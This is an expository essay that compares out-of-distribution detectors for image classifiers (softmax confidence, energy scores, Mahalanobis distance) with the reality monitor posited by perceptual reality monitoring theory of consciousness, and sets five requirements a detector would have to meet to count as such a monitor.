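# Out-of-distribution and anomaly detectors as candidate reality monitors

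## Perceptual reality monitoring and the detectors compared with it

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors and anomaly detectors are programs that run alongside a machine-learning system and score each of its inputs for how unusual or doubtful it is. Engineers use the score to decide when the system may act on its own output and when a person or a safe default should take over. Perceptual reality monitoring theory (PRM) is a theory of consciousness developed by the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau. According to PRM, the brain contains a mechanism that checks its own perceptual activity, and a perceptual state is conscious when this mechanism marks it as a reliable reflection of the world now. The detectors and PRM's mechanism appear to have a similar role, since in both cases one process perceives and another rates the result. Whether they are similar in more than this structure depends on what a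 detector's score measures.

Suppose a car has a neural network trained on thousands of photographs to sort road signs into about forty types. A cow steps in front of the camera. The network has no class for cows and must output one of its sign types, so it outputs "yield", and its detector outputs a score of 0.31. That score could be about whether the photograph resembles the training data, whether the label is correct, or whether the activity inside the network, which normally goes with a red-edged triangle, was caused by one on the road.

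The cow picture is strange, its label is wrong and there is no triangle, so it hardly matters which of these problems a detector responds to. In other cases the problems occur separately. A stop sign from a country missing from the training data makes an odd photograph, but the network may still label it correctly. A yield sign under snow is a familiar kind of object that the network may get wrong. If the car's software carries its percepts over from one video frame to the next to save computation, the pattern for "stop sign" might still be active two seconds after the car has passed the sign. A detector that looks for odd pictures will not flag this, because the picture of empty road is ordinary. The representation has persisted after its cause is gone, which is the kind of fault a reality monitor is meant to catch.

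### Scores, thresholds and how engineers grade them

A classifier receives an image as a grid of numbers, and each layer of the network computes new numbers from the previous layer's. Researchers call the activity of the inner layers hidden features, and usually mean the last inner layer, a list $h$ of perhaps several hundred numbers. Some patterns in $h$ occur with red borders in the image, others with white lettering. Consciousness researchers call this kind of pattern a first-order state, a representation of something in the world. A representation of the pattern itself would be a metarepresentation, or higher-order representation.

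From the hidden features the network computes one raw number per class. These are the logits:

$$z_k = w_k \cdot h + b_k$$

Training fixes the numbers $w_k$ and $b_k$ for each class $k$. The class with the largest logit becomes the label. Logits can have any size and either sign, but a further step can convert them into probabilities that add up to one.

A detector adds a function $s(x)$ that gives the input $x$ a single number, the detector score. By convention here, a high score means "familiar". The engineer picks a threshold $\tau$, and the system accepts the input if $s(x) \geq \tau$ and flags it otherwise. Inputs from the same source as the training data are in-distribution, and other inputs, such as the cow, are out-of-distribution. Some detectors compute the score from the classifier's logits, some from its hidden features, and some from the image alone.

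A stricter threshold accepts fewer cows but flags more real signs. Researchers therefore report metrics that don't depend on an engineer's choice of $\tau$. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen in-distribution input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

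Two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different FPR95s. For example, two detectors might each score 100 photographs of signs and 100 of animals. The first scores 90 of the animals below every sign and the other 10 above every sign. The second scores all the animals above the 10 lowest signs and below the other 90 signs. In both cases a sign outranks an animal in 9,000 of the 10,000 possible pairs, so both detectors have an AUROC of 0.90. But the first has an FPR95 of 10%, while the second has an FPR95 of 100%, because its threshold must be below every animal to admit 95 signs.

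Both figures measure how well a detector sorts inputs by source. A program that compared each photograph directly with stored photographs, without reading anything from the classifier, could score perfectly on both. A high AUROC is therefore not evidence that a detector monitors the system's own perception. Deciding whether it does requires an account of what monitoring perception would involve.

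### Why a perceiving system would need a reality monitor

*The perceptual reality monitoring theory*, by the philosopher Matthias Michel, gives the most compact statement of PRM. It starts from the fact that neurons that normally signal a face, an edge or a sound also fire when none is present. Some of this activity is noise. Face-selective neurons can fire as fast with no face in view as they would in response to one. Working memory also produces such activity. If a person memorises five objects in a scene and then spends ten seconds on a distraction with nothing on the screen, researchers can still decode from activity in visual areas what the objects were and where they stood. A strong expectation can activate the representation of a stimulus before the stimulus arrives. Mental imagery and dreams also activate these neurons without a matching stimulus.

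The noise corresponds to nothing, the memory may be an accurate record of ten seconds ago, and the expected stimulus may be about to appear. In all three cases, the person should not conclude from this activity that the thing is there now. Similar activity must therefore sometimes have different effects on belief and action. A system that cannot arrange this will brake for a stop sign that it is only remembering.

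The pattern of activity in sensory areas might be enough to determine whether an experience feels like seeing or imagining, because signals from the front of the brain and signals from the eyes arrive in different layers of the cortex. Defenders of PRM point to dreams and hallucinations, which pass for perception without matching input from the eyes. These cases count against the simple version of this local explanation, but they don't prove that a separate mechanism distinguishes perception from imagination.

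PRM posits a separate mechanism, which Michel and Lau call the perceptual reality monitor or "the discriminator", a term from generative adversarial networks, the machine-learning systems that inspired the theory. Michel places this mechanism at the border between perception and cognition, as the gateway through which perception influences cognition.

### Cues, pointers and stubborn beliefs

Some signals never reach the monitor, either because they are too weak or too brief or because they come from cells with no direct connection to it, such as those in the retina. The signals that do reach it have either external or internal causes, and the internally caused ones are either noise or top-down activity such as imagery. No single property of a signal reveals its origin, so Michel expects the monitor to combine several cues.

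Probably the most important is the signal-to-noise ratio, that is, how far the present activity stands above the usual level of noise. In the simplest form one can write it as

$$\frac{a - \mu}{\sigma}$$

with $a$ for the current activity, $\mu$ for the average activity when nothing is there, and $\sigma$ for the typical spread around that average. To take invented figures, thirty spikes per second is impressive in a population that idles at ten with a spread of five (a ratio of 4), and close to meaningless in one that idles at twenty-five (a ratio of 1). The absolute amount of activity is a poor guide, and the monitor needs some estimate of the noise. Michel thinks it more plausible that the monitor assumes a noise level than that it tracks one. A wrong assumption would then lead to systematic mistakes, and Michel explains blindsight this way, the condition in which people with damage to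 the primary visual cortex respond to things they report not seeing.

Cognitive control is another cue. If a red dot turns green because someone wills it to, the dot is probably imaginary. Michel adds that this cue is not enough, because people also control much of what they really perceive just by moving their eyes.

Predictability bears most directly on anomaly detectors. Signals that arise inside the system without the person's intention are usually less predictable than signals from outside, so a measure of surprise could be one part of a reality monitor. Surprise alone would not be enough, because real events often surprise people, and the monitor would mistake those events for hallucinations.

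The monitor's output is the most distinctive part of the theory. Michel borrows the programming concept of a pointer, a symbol that gives the memory address of some information without containing the information itself. If a computer stores today's date at address 100, any process that needs the date can follow a pointer to 100 and read it there, which programmers call dereferencing. Similarly, the monitor's output refers to a perceptual state by its address and adds a verdict. In words, the output would be roughly "101 reflects the world as it is right now" or "101 is internally generated." If the state at address 101 represents a red dot, the monitor's output does not include the red dot. The output is a metarepresentation because it is about a representation, and it is compact because it does not copy that representation's content.

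The evidence for this arrangement in brains is suggestive at best. In monkeys, activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, towards the front of the brain, differs between objects the animal is looking at and objects it is holding in working memory. A later study that Michel cites found similar representations of seen and remembered contents in visual cortex, but different rhythms of activity in lateral prefrontal cortex. This is roughly what we would expect if visual areas stored the content and prefrontal areas stored a judgment about its source. But the evidence shows only that prefrontal cortex contains information about the source, and does not show whether that information determines what the animal experiences. Michel describes the evidence for pointers in particular as preliminary.

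The pointer then goes to a general system for forming beliefs. When that system follows the pointer, it becomes strongly disposed to believe that there is a red dot in view, and this disposition persists despite contrary knowledge. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length end in arrowheads that point in opposite directions, and the lines still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Michel remarks that a headache doesn't go away in response to argument either. Lau calls this quality assertoric force.

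On Michel's account, a person consciously represents a feature when the monitor detects the state that carries it and sends a pointer to that state to the belief system. If a red dot activates the visual neurons as usual but a malfunction prevents the monitor from detecting this activity, the person is not aware of seeing the dot and is not inclined to believe it is there, though the activity may still guide behaviour. Michel offers this only as an explanation of why some states are conscious and others are not. Explaining why red looks the way it does requires a further theory.

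Many detector scores are presented as measures of confidence. Michel speculates that the brain reuses some of the reality monitor's computations when people rate their confidence in a judgement. If so, confidence ratings and reality monitoring would share some computations but serve different functions.

A reality monitor may not need to flag the cow. Michel says the monitor's main function is to hold back *internally generated* signals, but light from a real animal set off the network's "yield" pattern. A monitor with that function might well pass the pattern, and the car would then be like a person under an illusion, perceiving a sign and wrongly taking it for real. Michel also describes the monitor's verdict more broadly, as information about how reliably a signal represents the world, and on that description the pattern ought to fail. Stubborn illusions favour the narrower description,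 because an illusory length evidently gets past whatever monitor people have. A detector that flags the cow is therefore useful, but it may be performing a function that a reality monitor doesn't need. When the stop sign lingers in the network after the car has driven past, a reality monitor should flag it, but a detector of odd pictures would miss it.

### From the theory to five requirements

PRM's defenders have had to explain why stacking one process on another isn't enough for consciousness. The vision scientist Adrien Doerig and colleagues raised a dilemma for higher-order theories, which hold that consciousness requires a representation of one's own mental states. If "higher-order" means any two-stage computation, then a network of a few nodes qualifies as conscious, which seems absurd. If it means thought in the everyday sense, the theory can't be used to assess systems unlike human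 beings. A classifier with a detector on top is a two-stage computation, so the first half of the dilemma applies to it.

Michel and Lau, in *Higher-order theories do just fine*, reply that the monitor has to do three things. It must distinguish activity that arises within the system from activity that the outside world triggers, distinguish meaningful signal from noise, and send its output to a general system for belief and rational decision. They call the third the most important, since a monitor without that connection would not be performing the function at all. They judged that no AI system of the time managed this, whatever its size. That judgement predates current AI agents, which plan and act over long tasks, and it needs to be checked again for each system.

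A more formal list exists for AI. The method in *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025) is to take neuroscientific theories of consciousness, derive from them properties that one can look for in a machine, and let the presence or absence of those properties inform how likely one thinks it that the machine is conscious. Higher-order theories, with PRM in the leading part, yield these indicators among others:

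- HOT-1: perception modules that are generative, top-down or noisy.
- HOT-2: metacognitive monitoring that separates reliable perceptual representations from noise.
- HOT-3: agency under the guidance of a general system for forming beliefs and selecting actions, together with a strong disposition to update beliefs in line with what the monitoring puts out.

HOT-1 is included because a monitor needs something to sort, and HOT-2 is the monitor. The reasoning behind HOT-3 goes beyond assertoric force. A label inside a machine means "real" if the system as a whole treats the contents that carry it as real, by reasoning from them and acting on them. Without that use, the label is just a number, whatever the programmer named the variable.

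These indicators are broad, so a detector could seem to satisfy HOT-2 just by giving blurry images a low score. Michel's account of the mechanism is more precise. Together with the three tasks from Michel and Lau, it gives five requirements for a reality monitor.

1. The same perceptual activity can have several causes. There must be noise, memory, expectation or imagery that can produce the activity which the world also produces. A plain road-sign classifier does badly here. Once training is over, its hidden features depend on the incoming image and on nothing else. Different images can produce similar features, which is how a cow comes to resemble a sign, but the cause lies in the input every time.

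2. The monitor has access to that activity. It has to receive the perceptual state, or something that carries enough information about it. A program that inspects only the photograph may be an excellent judge of photographs, and it would give the same score whatever was going on in the network.

3. The monitor's verdict concerns whether the activity reflects the world now. "Now" excludes accurate memories. "Reflects the world" excludes scores for rarity, since rare things exist, and it excludes scores for the correctness of a label in so far as a lucky guess can be correct.

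4. The verdict refers to a particular state. Someone can look at a real cup while imagining a second one beside it. A single verdict on the whole of vision at that moment would be wrong about one cup or the other, so the output must somehow indicate which state it is about.

5. The output goes to a general belief and action system that is disposed to accept it. The disposition must be strong enough to persist when the system has other grounds for doubt, and the system must be general, so that the resulting belief can bear on any decision for which it is relevant. An alarm that stops the car whenever a score falls below 0.4 affects action, but it gives the car nothing to believe.

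These requirements are not equally well supported. Those about multiple causes, the verdict and the belief system each have a counterpart among the indicators, and they follow from the purpose of a monitor under PRM. The access requirement is nearly a matter of definition. The requirement that a monitor refer to a particular state has no indicator of its own, and the pointer is one hypothesis about how a brain could meet it. Someone could accept PRM and reject pointers, provided that some other mechanism signaled to the belief system which contents to trust.

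Meeting all five conditions would still not settle whether a machine could be conscious in practice. Michel and Lau accept that an artificial system with a working reality monitor would in principle be conscious, but they do not insist on it. They suspect that a monitor that matches a human one in real time, connected to the right kind of sensory system and a general reasoner, might need hardware so similar to a nervous system that it would be effectively biological.

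### Objections to the theory

PRM has many rivals. *In Consciousness We Trust* (2022), Phillips and Brown's review of Lau's book of that title, cites a survey that lists twenty-two theories of consciousness and presents them as only a selection. According to global workspace theories, a state is conscious when it becomes available to many systems at once, such as memory, planning and report. According to local theories, the right sort of activity in sensory areas is enough. If a local theory is correct, adding a detector to a network's perceptual layers will not affect whether those layers are conscious.

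The review's main complaint is that PRM remains underspecified in many respects, and is more a promising sketch and roadmap for further work than a finished theory. Lau describes the monitor's computations mostly by analogy with generative adversarial networks. Phillips and Brown cannot tell what the monitor is supposed to tag. It might be the activity of single neurons, of populations, of one level in the visual hierarchy, or of the whole hierarchy. This ambiguity makes it hard to compare the monitor with detectors, because some detectors score a whole image and others score the activity of a chosen layer. Which kind is the right comparison depends on what the monitor tags.

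Michel's later chapter is not a reply to the review, but it supplies some of what Phillips and Brown found missing. It names cues, describes an output, and roughly specifies the unit being monitored. The monitor points to a state that represents a feature, such as a red dot at a certain place, so a score for an entire scene is too coarse. The chapter does not give the parts an engineer would need first, which are a rule for weighing the cues against each other and an account of how the monitor learns which address holds what.

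Phillips and Brown raise a related problem about imagery. They ask whether a single decision sorts activity into noise, perception, memory and imagination, or whether several related processes do. Michel allows the monitor to output "internally generated" as well as "reflects the world". This suits imagery, since people are conscious of what they imagine and seldom mistake it for what they see. But it also means that a state can be conscious without being classified as reflecting the world, and it seems to be conscious simply because the monitor points to it. The usual summary of PRM, on which a state becomes conscious by being marked as reliable, therefore fits ordinary perception much better than daydreaming.

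Non-human animals pose a further difficulty. Lau doubts that many other species have a reality monitor, which in humans is supposed to sit in the prefrontal cortex. Phillips and Brown ask how creatures without a prefrontal cortex then manage, since their sensory neurons are presumably as noisy as ours. The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming and Michel offer a partial answer in their work on "sensory horizons", the distances at which animals can detect what is around them. *Looking ahead* (2026), their response to critics of that work, connects reality monitoring with planning. Light scatters quickly in water, so a fish tends to see predators and prey late and has to react at once. An animal on land can see much further and has time to imagine possible moves, so it needs to keep those moves apart from the scene in front of it. This explains why some animals could do without a way of telling imagination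 from perception. It does less to explain how animals cope with noise, which affects fish as much as any other animal. If fish have a simpler filter for noise, PRM's defenders still need to explain why that filter does not count as a reality monitor.

In *Silver bullets and sensory horizons*, one of the commentaries on the same work, Herzog and Doerig raise the objection that matters most for machines. They argue that functions such as reality monitoring can be implemented without consciousness, so too much of the explanation rests on too few factors. Phillips and Brown make a similar point about Lau's view, that one can easily conceive of a system with a reality monitor and no experience. Lau's defence relies on a general functionalism, the view that information processing is all that matters for the mind, so anyone who rejects functionalism has little reason to accept the defence. Michel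 makes a weaker claim, that a robot with a reality monitor and a belief system is as good a guess as any at what a conscious machine would look like. The five requirements can therefore establish whether a detector is a reality monitor in PRM's sense, but inferring consciousness from that also requires PRM to be true.

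## Softmax confidence and energy scores

The simplest detectors use only the classifier's logits. An engineer can add one to a trained network in a line or two of code, without retraining. The two best-known scores of this kind are maximum softmax probability and energy, which are computed from the same logits but discard different information.

### From logits to a score

Write $f_i(x)$ for the logit of class $i$ on input $x$. The softmax function turns the logits of $K$ classes into probabilities. It raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

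$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

Maximum softmax probability, or softmax confidence, is the largest of a classifier's softmax outputs. With forty classes it cannot fall below 1/40, and it approaches 1 as one logit becomes much larger than the rest.

Energy uses only the sum in the denominator:

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

The temperature $T$ rescales the logits and is usually 1. Because of the minus sign, large logits give low energy, and inputs with low energy count as familiar. The detector score is therefore $-E(x)$, so that familiar inputs score higher.

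Suppose the road-sign network has three classes: yield, stop and speed limit. One photograph produces the logits (5, 1, 0). Their exponentials are 148.4, 2.7 and 1.0, which add up to 152.1. The confidence is 148.4/152.1 = 0.976, and the energy is −log 152.1 = −5.02. Another photograph produces (10, 6, 5), so every logit is higher by 5. Each exponential grows by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the confidence is still 0.976. The energy depends only on the sum of the exponentials, so it drops by 5 to −10.02.

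Softmax confidence depends only on the gaps between logits, while energy also depends on their overall level. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), an evaluation of detectors for plant-disease classifiers, gives this difference as the reason to prefer energy. If a logit measures how much evidence the network has found for a class, then softmax confidence measures how one-sided the evidence is, and energy measures roughly how much there is in total. The two scores can disagree. For example, a sign that looks equally like "yield" and "stop", with logits of (5, 5, 0), has a confidence of only 0.498, but its energy of −5.70 indicates a more familiar input than the clear yield sign's energy of −5.02.

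A short identity connects the scores at $T = 1$:

$$\log \max_i p_i(x) = E(x) + \max_i f_i(x)$$

In the example, −5.02 + 5 and −10.02 + 10 both come to −0.02, the logarithm of 0.976. Familiar images tend to have lower energy and a higher top logit than unfamiliar ones, so adding the two terms cancels much of the difference that a detector needs.

### The original experiments

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) made softmax confidence the standard baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They tested how well it predicted a classifier's own errors and how well it detected inputs from other datasets. To test detection, they trained networks on one dataset, mixed its test images with images from another, and measured how well confidence separated the two. A network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes,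 separated its own test images from pictures of indoor and outdoor scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. A network trained on handwritten digits reached 0.85 against printed letters. Results varied more in language. A part-of-speech tagger trained on the *Wall Street Journal* reached 0.80 when detecting tweets but only 0.61 when detecting blog posts, whose style is closer to a newspaper's.

When Hendrycks and Gimpel gave the digit network random noise, its average confidence was 91%. Yet the AUROC for separating noise from digits was 0.90, because most real digits received even higher confidence. Softmax confidence is therefore fairly useful for ranking inputs but badly misleading as a probability. It is misleading partly because softmax exponentiates the logits, so a modest increase in one logit can change the probabilities a lot.

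*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed replacing softmax confidence with an energy score. In one example, the classifier's softmax confidence was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a picture of a house number, but the energies were −11.19 and −7.11. Across six out-of-distribution image datasets, using energy instead of softmax confidence cut a CIFAR-10 network's average FPR95 from 51.04% to 33.01% without changing its weights.

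In the same experiment, AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on two of the six collections. The improvement was concentrated around the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. On the harder CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, energy reduced FPR95 from 80.41% to 73.60%, so the detector still accepted nearly three out of four unfamiliar images. Liu and colleagues reduced FPR95 on CIFAR-10 much further, to 3.32%, by retraining the network on a large set of outlier images, with a penalty whenever an outlier's energy was too low or a familiar image's was too high. The retrained detector's success depends on how well those outliers match the unfamiliar images it is later given.

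### Why energy is not automatically a density

Liu and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to prefer energy, namely that it is aligned with the probability density of the inputs, or how likely such an input is to occur. The idea builds on Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier is Secretly an Energy Based Model*. An energy-based model gives every possible input an energy and converts energies into densities:

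$$p(x) = \frac{e^{-E(x)}}{Z}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \log p(x) = -E(x) - \log Z$$

$Z$ is the total of $e^{-E(x)}$ over all possible inputs. Nobody can compute it for photographs, but *Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) points out that a detector that only ranks inputs can ignore it, because it is the same for every photograph. If we read the classifier this way, ranking inputs by energy is equivalent to ranking them by density.

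But the equation only defines a density from the logits, and ordinary training does not ensure that this density resembles the real distribution of road-sign photographs. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the softmax probability of the correct label. Adding a number $c(x)$, which can differ for each image, to all of an image's logits leaves every probability and the loss unchanged, but shifts the energy by $-c(x)$. Two classifiers could therefore have the same probabilities, accuracy and loss on every image, and still rank those images by energy in opposite orders.

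Liu and colleagues argue, correctly, that training tends to lower the energy of the training images. For example, suppose three logits all start at 0 and the correct label is "yield". One gradient step of size 1, applied directly to the logits, moves them to (0.67, −0.33, −0.33) and lowers the energy from −1.10 to −1.22. But this is a by-product of getting the label right. The effect fades once the network is confident, and no term in the loss raises the energy of images outside the training set.

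Grathwohl and colleagues added the missing term by training a network to fit the density as well as to classify, which required drawing artificial images from the model throughout training. If energy worked well because it represents density, this network's energy should have been an excellent detector. But its AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers was 0.67, while the same network's softmax confidence reached 0.89. Liu and colleagues report 0.91 on that task for the energy of an ordinary classifier. The density training was only approximate, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that energy works well for some other reason.

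### Confidence far from the training data

Softmax confidence can rise toward 1 as inputs get further from anything in the training set. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for ReLU networks, a very common type whose units pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. If almost any input $x$ is multiplied by a factor $\alpha$, the network's softmax confidence approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows.

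The proof uses the fact that a ReLU network divides the input space into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. An input that moves outward along a straight line must eventually enter a region that it never leaves. From then on each logit changes at a constant rate, so the gaps between logits grow without limit unless two classes have exactly the same weights in that region. For example, if the logits along some line are $2\alpha$ and $\alpha$, confidence rises from 0.73 at $\alpha = 1$ to 0.993 at $\alpha = 5$. Dividing the logits by a fixed temperature delays this rise but does not prevent it.

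The energy score can also fail. In the same example, it falls from −2.31 to −10.01, which means the input is scored as increasingly in-distribution. The energy falls like this whenever at least one logit keeps rising along the line.

Hein and colleagues note that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values have a maximum and an image cannot be scaled up forever. They also show that the softmax function is not at fault. A radial basis function network, which computes its logits from distances to the training examples, assigns nearly equal probabilities to all classes far from the data.

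In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) argue that this kind of extrapolation matters less in practice than one might fear. Softmax confidence reaches AUROCs between 0.75 and 0.99 on out-of-distribution benchmarks, even though researchers often say it cannot detect unfamiliar inputs. The paper's explanation is that a deep network acts as a filter, because its later layers respond to features that separate the training classes. An unfamiliar image rarely produces those features in their usual strength and combination, so it tends to land near a boundary between classes, where confidence is low.

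The arrangement of those boundaries can also affect how well confidence detects out-of-distribution inputs, even when accuracy stays the same. Pearce and colleagues trained a small network on three kinds of digit, with the weights of its last layer fixed in various layouts. Every version classified about 99.5% of the digits correctly, but only an evenly spread layout, or one the network learned itself, also gave high AUROCs for separating digits from pictures of clothing.

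"Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty" found that the failures of softmax confidence on standard benchmarks came less from extrapolation than from overlap, where images from inside and outside the training distribution produce similar features in the last layer. For example, if an image of a cow has the same last-layer features as a yield sign, it also has the same logits, and no formula applied to the logits can separate the two.

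### Ambiguous photographs and familiar stripes

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that logit scores do not separate doubt about which known label fits from doubt about whether any of them does. Either kind of doubt can be high while the other is low, and the paper reports experiments on both cases.

Some ordinary inputs are ambiguous. ImageNet-1k is a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and many of them show several objects, such as a laptop and a coffee mug on a desk. Li and colleagues used human annotations to find the images with more than one valid label. These images come from the same source as the training data, but the networks' predictions were markedly less confident for them than for other ImageNet images. Logit scores barely separated them from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from classes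 outside the 1,000, with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The energy score had the same problem, even though its formula can rate an image as familiar when two labels tie with high logits.

Other inputs are out-of-distribution, yet the classifier is confident about them. Every logit score performed at about chance level in detecting images from the "striped" category of a texture dataset. One plausible reason is that stripes are strong evidence for some ImageNet classes, such as zebra. In a smaller demonstration, Li and colleagues trained a network only on cars and trucks, so it never needed to learn what distinguishes a dog from a truck. When they showed it dogs, it classified many of them as trucks, with the same spread of confidence as it had for real trucks.

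Multi-label pictures and stripes are cases that bring out the failure, so we can't use them to estimate how often it occurs. A broader test covered 14 pretrained image models and three collections of foreign images. Averaged over all of them, softmax confidence had an FPR95 of 66.5%, and the largest logit, energy and entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread) were also above 60%. A random score would accept 95% of foreign images at this threshold, so these scores carry some information, but not enough to reject most foreign images. Larger models did better, but even with a very large one pretrained on internet-scale data, the softmax score accepted 56% of ImageNet-OOD.

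The paper's language experiment is harder to interpret. A model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another accepted at least 95% of the examples from a different dataset, which is no better than chance. But that dataset has the same task and the same three possible answers, so the model's confidence may well have been justified. The result is a failure if the engineer wanted to detect a new source of text, but it may not be if the goal was to detect likely mistakes.

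Li and colleagues conclude that no adjustment to the scoring formula can fix the mismatch. Even an ensemble, which averages the predictions of several networks, yields probabilities over the same list of labels.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Energy's advantage over softmax depends heavily on the network. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Kim, Yoon and Jin, 2026) compares many scores on a CIFAR-10 network and ten ImageNet networks of different designs. The table gives some of its results, with AUROC first and FPR95 second.

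| Network | Softmax confidence | Largest logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 0.90 / 51.7% | 0.90 / 40.7% | 0.90 / 40.4% |
| ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 0.81 / 68.6% | 0.84 / 64.5% | 0.84 / 64.9% |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | 0.81 / 66.0% | 0.77 / 65.6% | 0.72 / 70.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B (ImageNet) | 0.80 / 62.8% | 0.74 / 69.2% | 0.58 / 87.0% |
| Average of ten ImageNet networks | 0.81 / 65.5% | 0.79 / 64.9% | 0.74 / 72.1% |

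Energy still outperforms softmax confidence on the older ResNet designs. On ConvNeXt-B, energy does not do much better than guessing, while softmax confidence gets hardly any worse. This fits the argument about shifted logits. The training loss does not fix the overall level of the logits, so that level may carry useful information in one design and very little in another. Energy and the largest logit often give similar results because the largest logit makes up most of the energy score, about 98% for familiar images on ResNet-50.

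Kim and colleagues' proposed method performs best in that comparison, with an average AUROC of 0.86 and FPR95 of 52.8%. It multiplies the hidden features by a factor before computing the energy. The factor is larger when activity is spread over many units, and smaller when a large share of the activity counts against the predicted class. The gain therefore comes from using information beyond the logits.

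*Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) improves on energy using only the logits, scoring an image by the gap between the top logit and the others. On three difficult sets of out-of-distribution images, with a ResNet-50, this score reached an average AUROC of 0.75 and FPR95 of 82.9%, against 0.71 and 86.4% for energy. Like softmax confidence, the gap is the same for logits of (5, 1, 0) and (10, 6, 5), so the overall logit level that energy was meant to preserve apparently helped little here.

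*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) is the hardest test so far. It uses 655 images from the ImageNet validation set that were verified to belong to none of the 1,000 classes, such as a Denison barb, a small freshwater fish, labeled "electric ray". The paper tested 21 detectors on eight classifiers, and the lowest FPR95 was 64.4%. On each classifier, the detector with the lowest FPR95 used hidden features in some way, and none of these detectors was a logit score.

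Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested models that compare a picture with written class names. The similarities between picture and names serve as logits, so the list of labels can be changed without changing the network. With only the 1,000 ImageNet names, the best logit scores averaged an FPR95 of 77.8% over eight models. The average fell to 58.6% when the researchers added language-model-generated names of similar things outside the list, and to 13.8% when they added the true names of the out-of-distribution objects. No real detector could have those true names in advance. But the images and networks were the same throughout, so much of the difficulty must lie in the list of labels.

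### What a logit score is about

A logit score mostly measures how clearly the evidence favours one of the known labels, or how much evidence there is for all of them together. The third requirement for a reality monitor is that it judge whether the perceptual activity reflects the world now, which is a different question. But random noise usually gives the known labels weaker or less decisive support than a real object does, so a low score can sometimes reveal activity that is only noise.

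Even this overlap is only approximate. In Michel's account, the monitor compares present activity with the level expected when nothing is there. The energy score is something like a measure of present activity, but it provides no such baseline. Engineers set the threshold from photographs of real signs, so it marks the weak end of normal perception and includes no measurement of what the network does when nothing is there. It therefore doesn't serve as the baseline, even though Michel allows that the brain may simply assume a noise level.

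Softmax confidence can also be low when the network is responding to a real object. If a sign is covered in snow, the network may give "yield" and "stop" similar probabilities, even though the car should still treat the sign as real. Confidence can also stay high after the car has passed a stop sign. If the software carries over the hidden features from two seconds ago, it also carries over the logits. With logits of 10 for "stop" and 6 and 5 for the other two classes, the confidence is still 0.976 and the energy still −10.02, although the road ahead is empty. A detector that uses only the logits cannot flag the carried-over sign without also having flagged the real one.

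## Mahalanobis distance in a network's hidden features

A classifier's logits leave out much of the information in its hidden features. A road-sign network, for example, may compute forty logits from several hundred features, so the features can change in many directions without changing any logit. A detector that uses the features directly can respond to those changes. The best-known detector of this kind uses Mahalanobis distance, which measures distance in units of the data's usual spread.

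### How the distance works

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this distance into a detector for any trained classifier. The engineer runs the training images through the network again and records the hidden features $h$ of each one. Averaging them class by class gives a mean $\mu_c$ for each class $c$. The engineer then measures how the features scatter around their class means, pools this over all classes, and stores it in one covariance matrix $\Sigma$. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each feature, and the other entries record which features rise and fall together. A new input gets a (squared) distance to every class:

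$$d_c(x) = (h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

The detector score is minus the smallest of these distances.

Suppose there are only two features, which vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25, and the mean for "yield" is (0, 0). An input at (3, 0) has a distance of 9/4 = 2.25. An input at (0, 1.5) has a distance of 2.25/0.25 = 9, although its Euclidean distance from the mean is half as large. The second distance is larger because yield signs often differ from the mean by 3 in the first feature but hardly ever by 1.5 in the second.

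Lee and colleagues justify the method by a link with softmax. If each class's features follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution and all classes share the same covariance, then the correct class probabilities have exactly the softmax form. Expanding the distance shows what the detector adds:

$$-\tfrac{1}{2} d_c(x) = \left[\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} h - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top \Sigma^{-1} \mu_c\right] - \tfrac{1}{2} h^\top \Sigma^{-1} h$$

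The bracket is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, like a logit. The last term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the softmax but remains in the distance. If the mean for "stop" is at (8, 0), an input at (0, 0) is at distance 0 from "yield" and 16 from "stop", and an input at (0, 1.5) is at 9 and 25. The difference is 16 for both inputs, so softmax gives "yield" a probability of 0.9997 each time, and only the distance shows that the second input is unusual.

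The link doesn't prove that real features are Gaussian, because other distributions also lead to softmax probabilities. Lee and colleagues say only that the features "might" be Gaussian. As support, they report that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean is about as accurate as using the original classifier.

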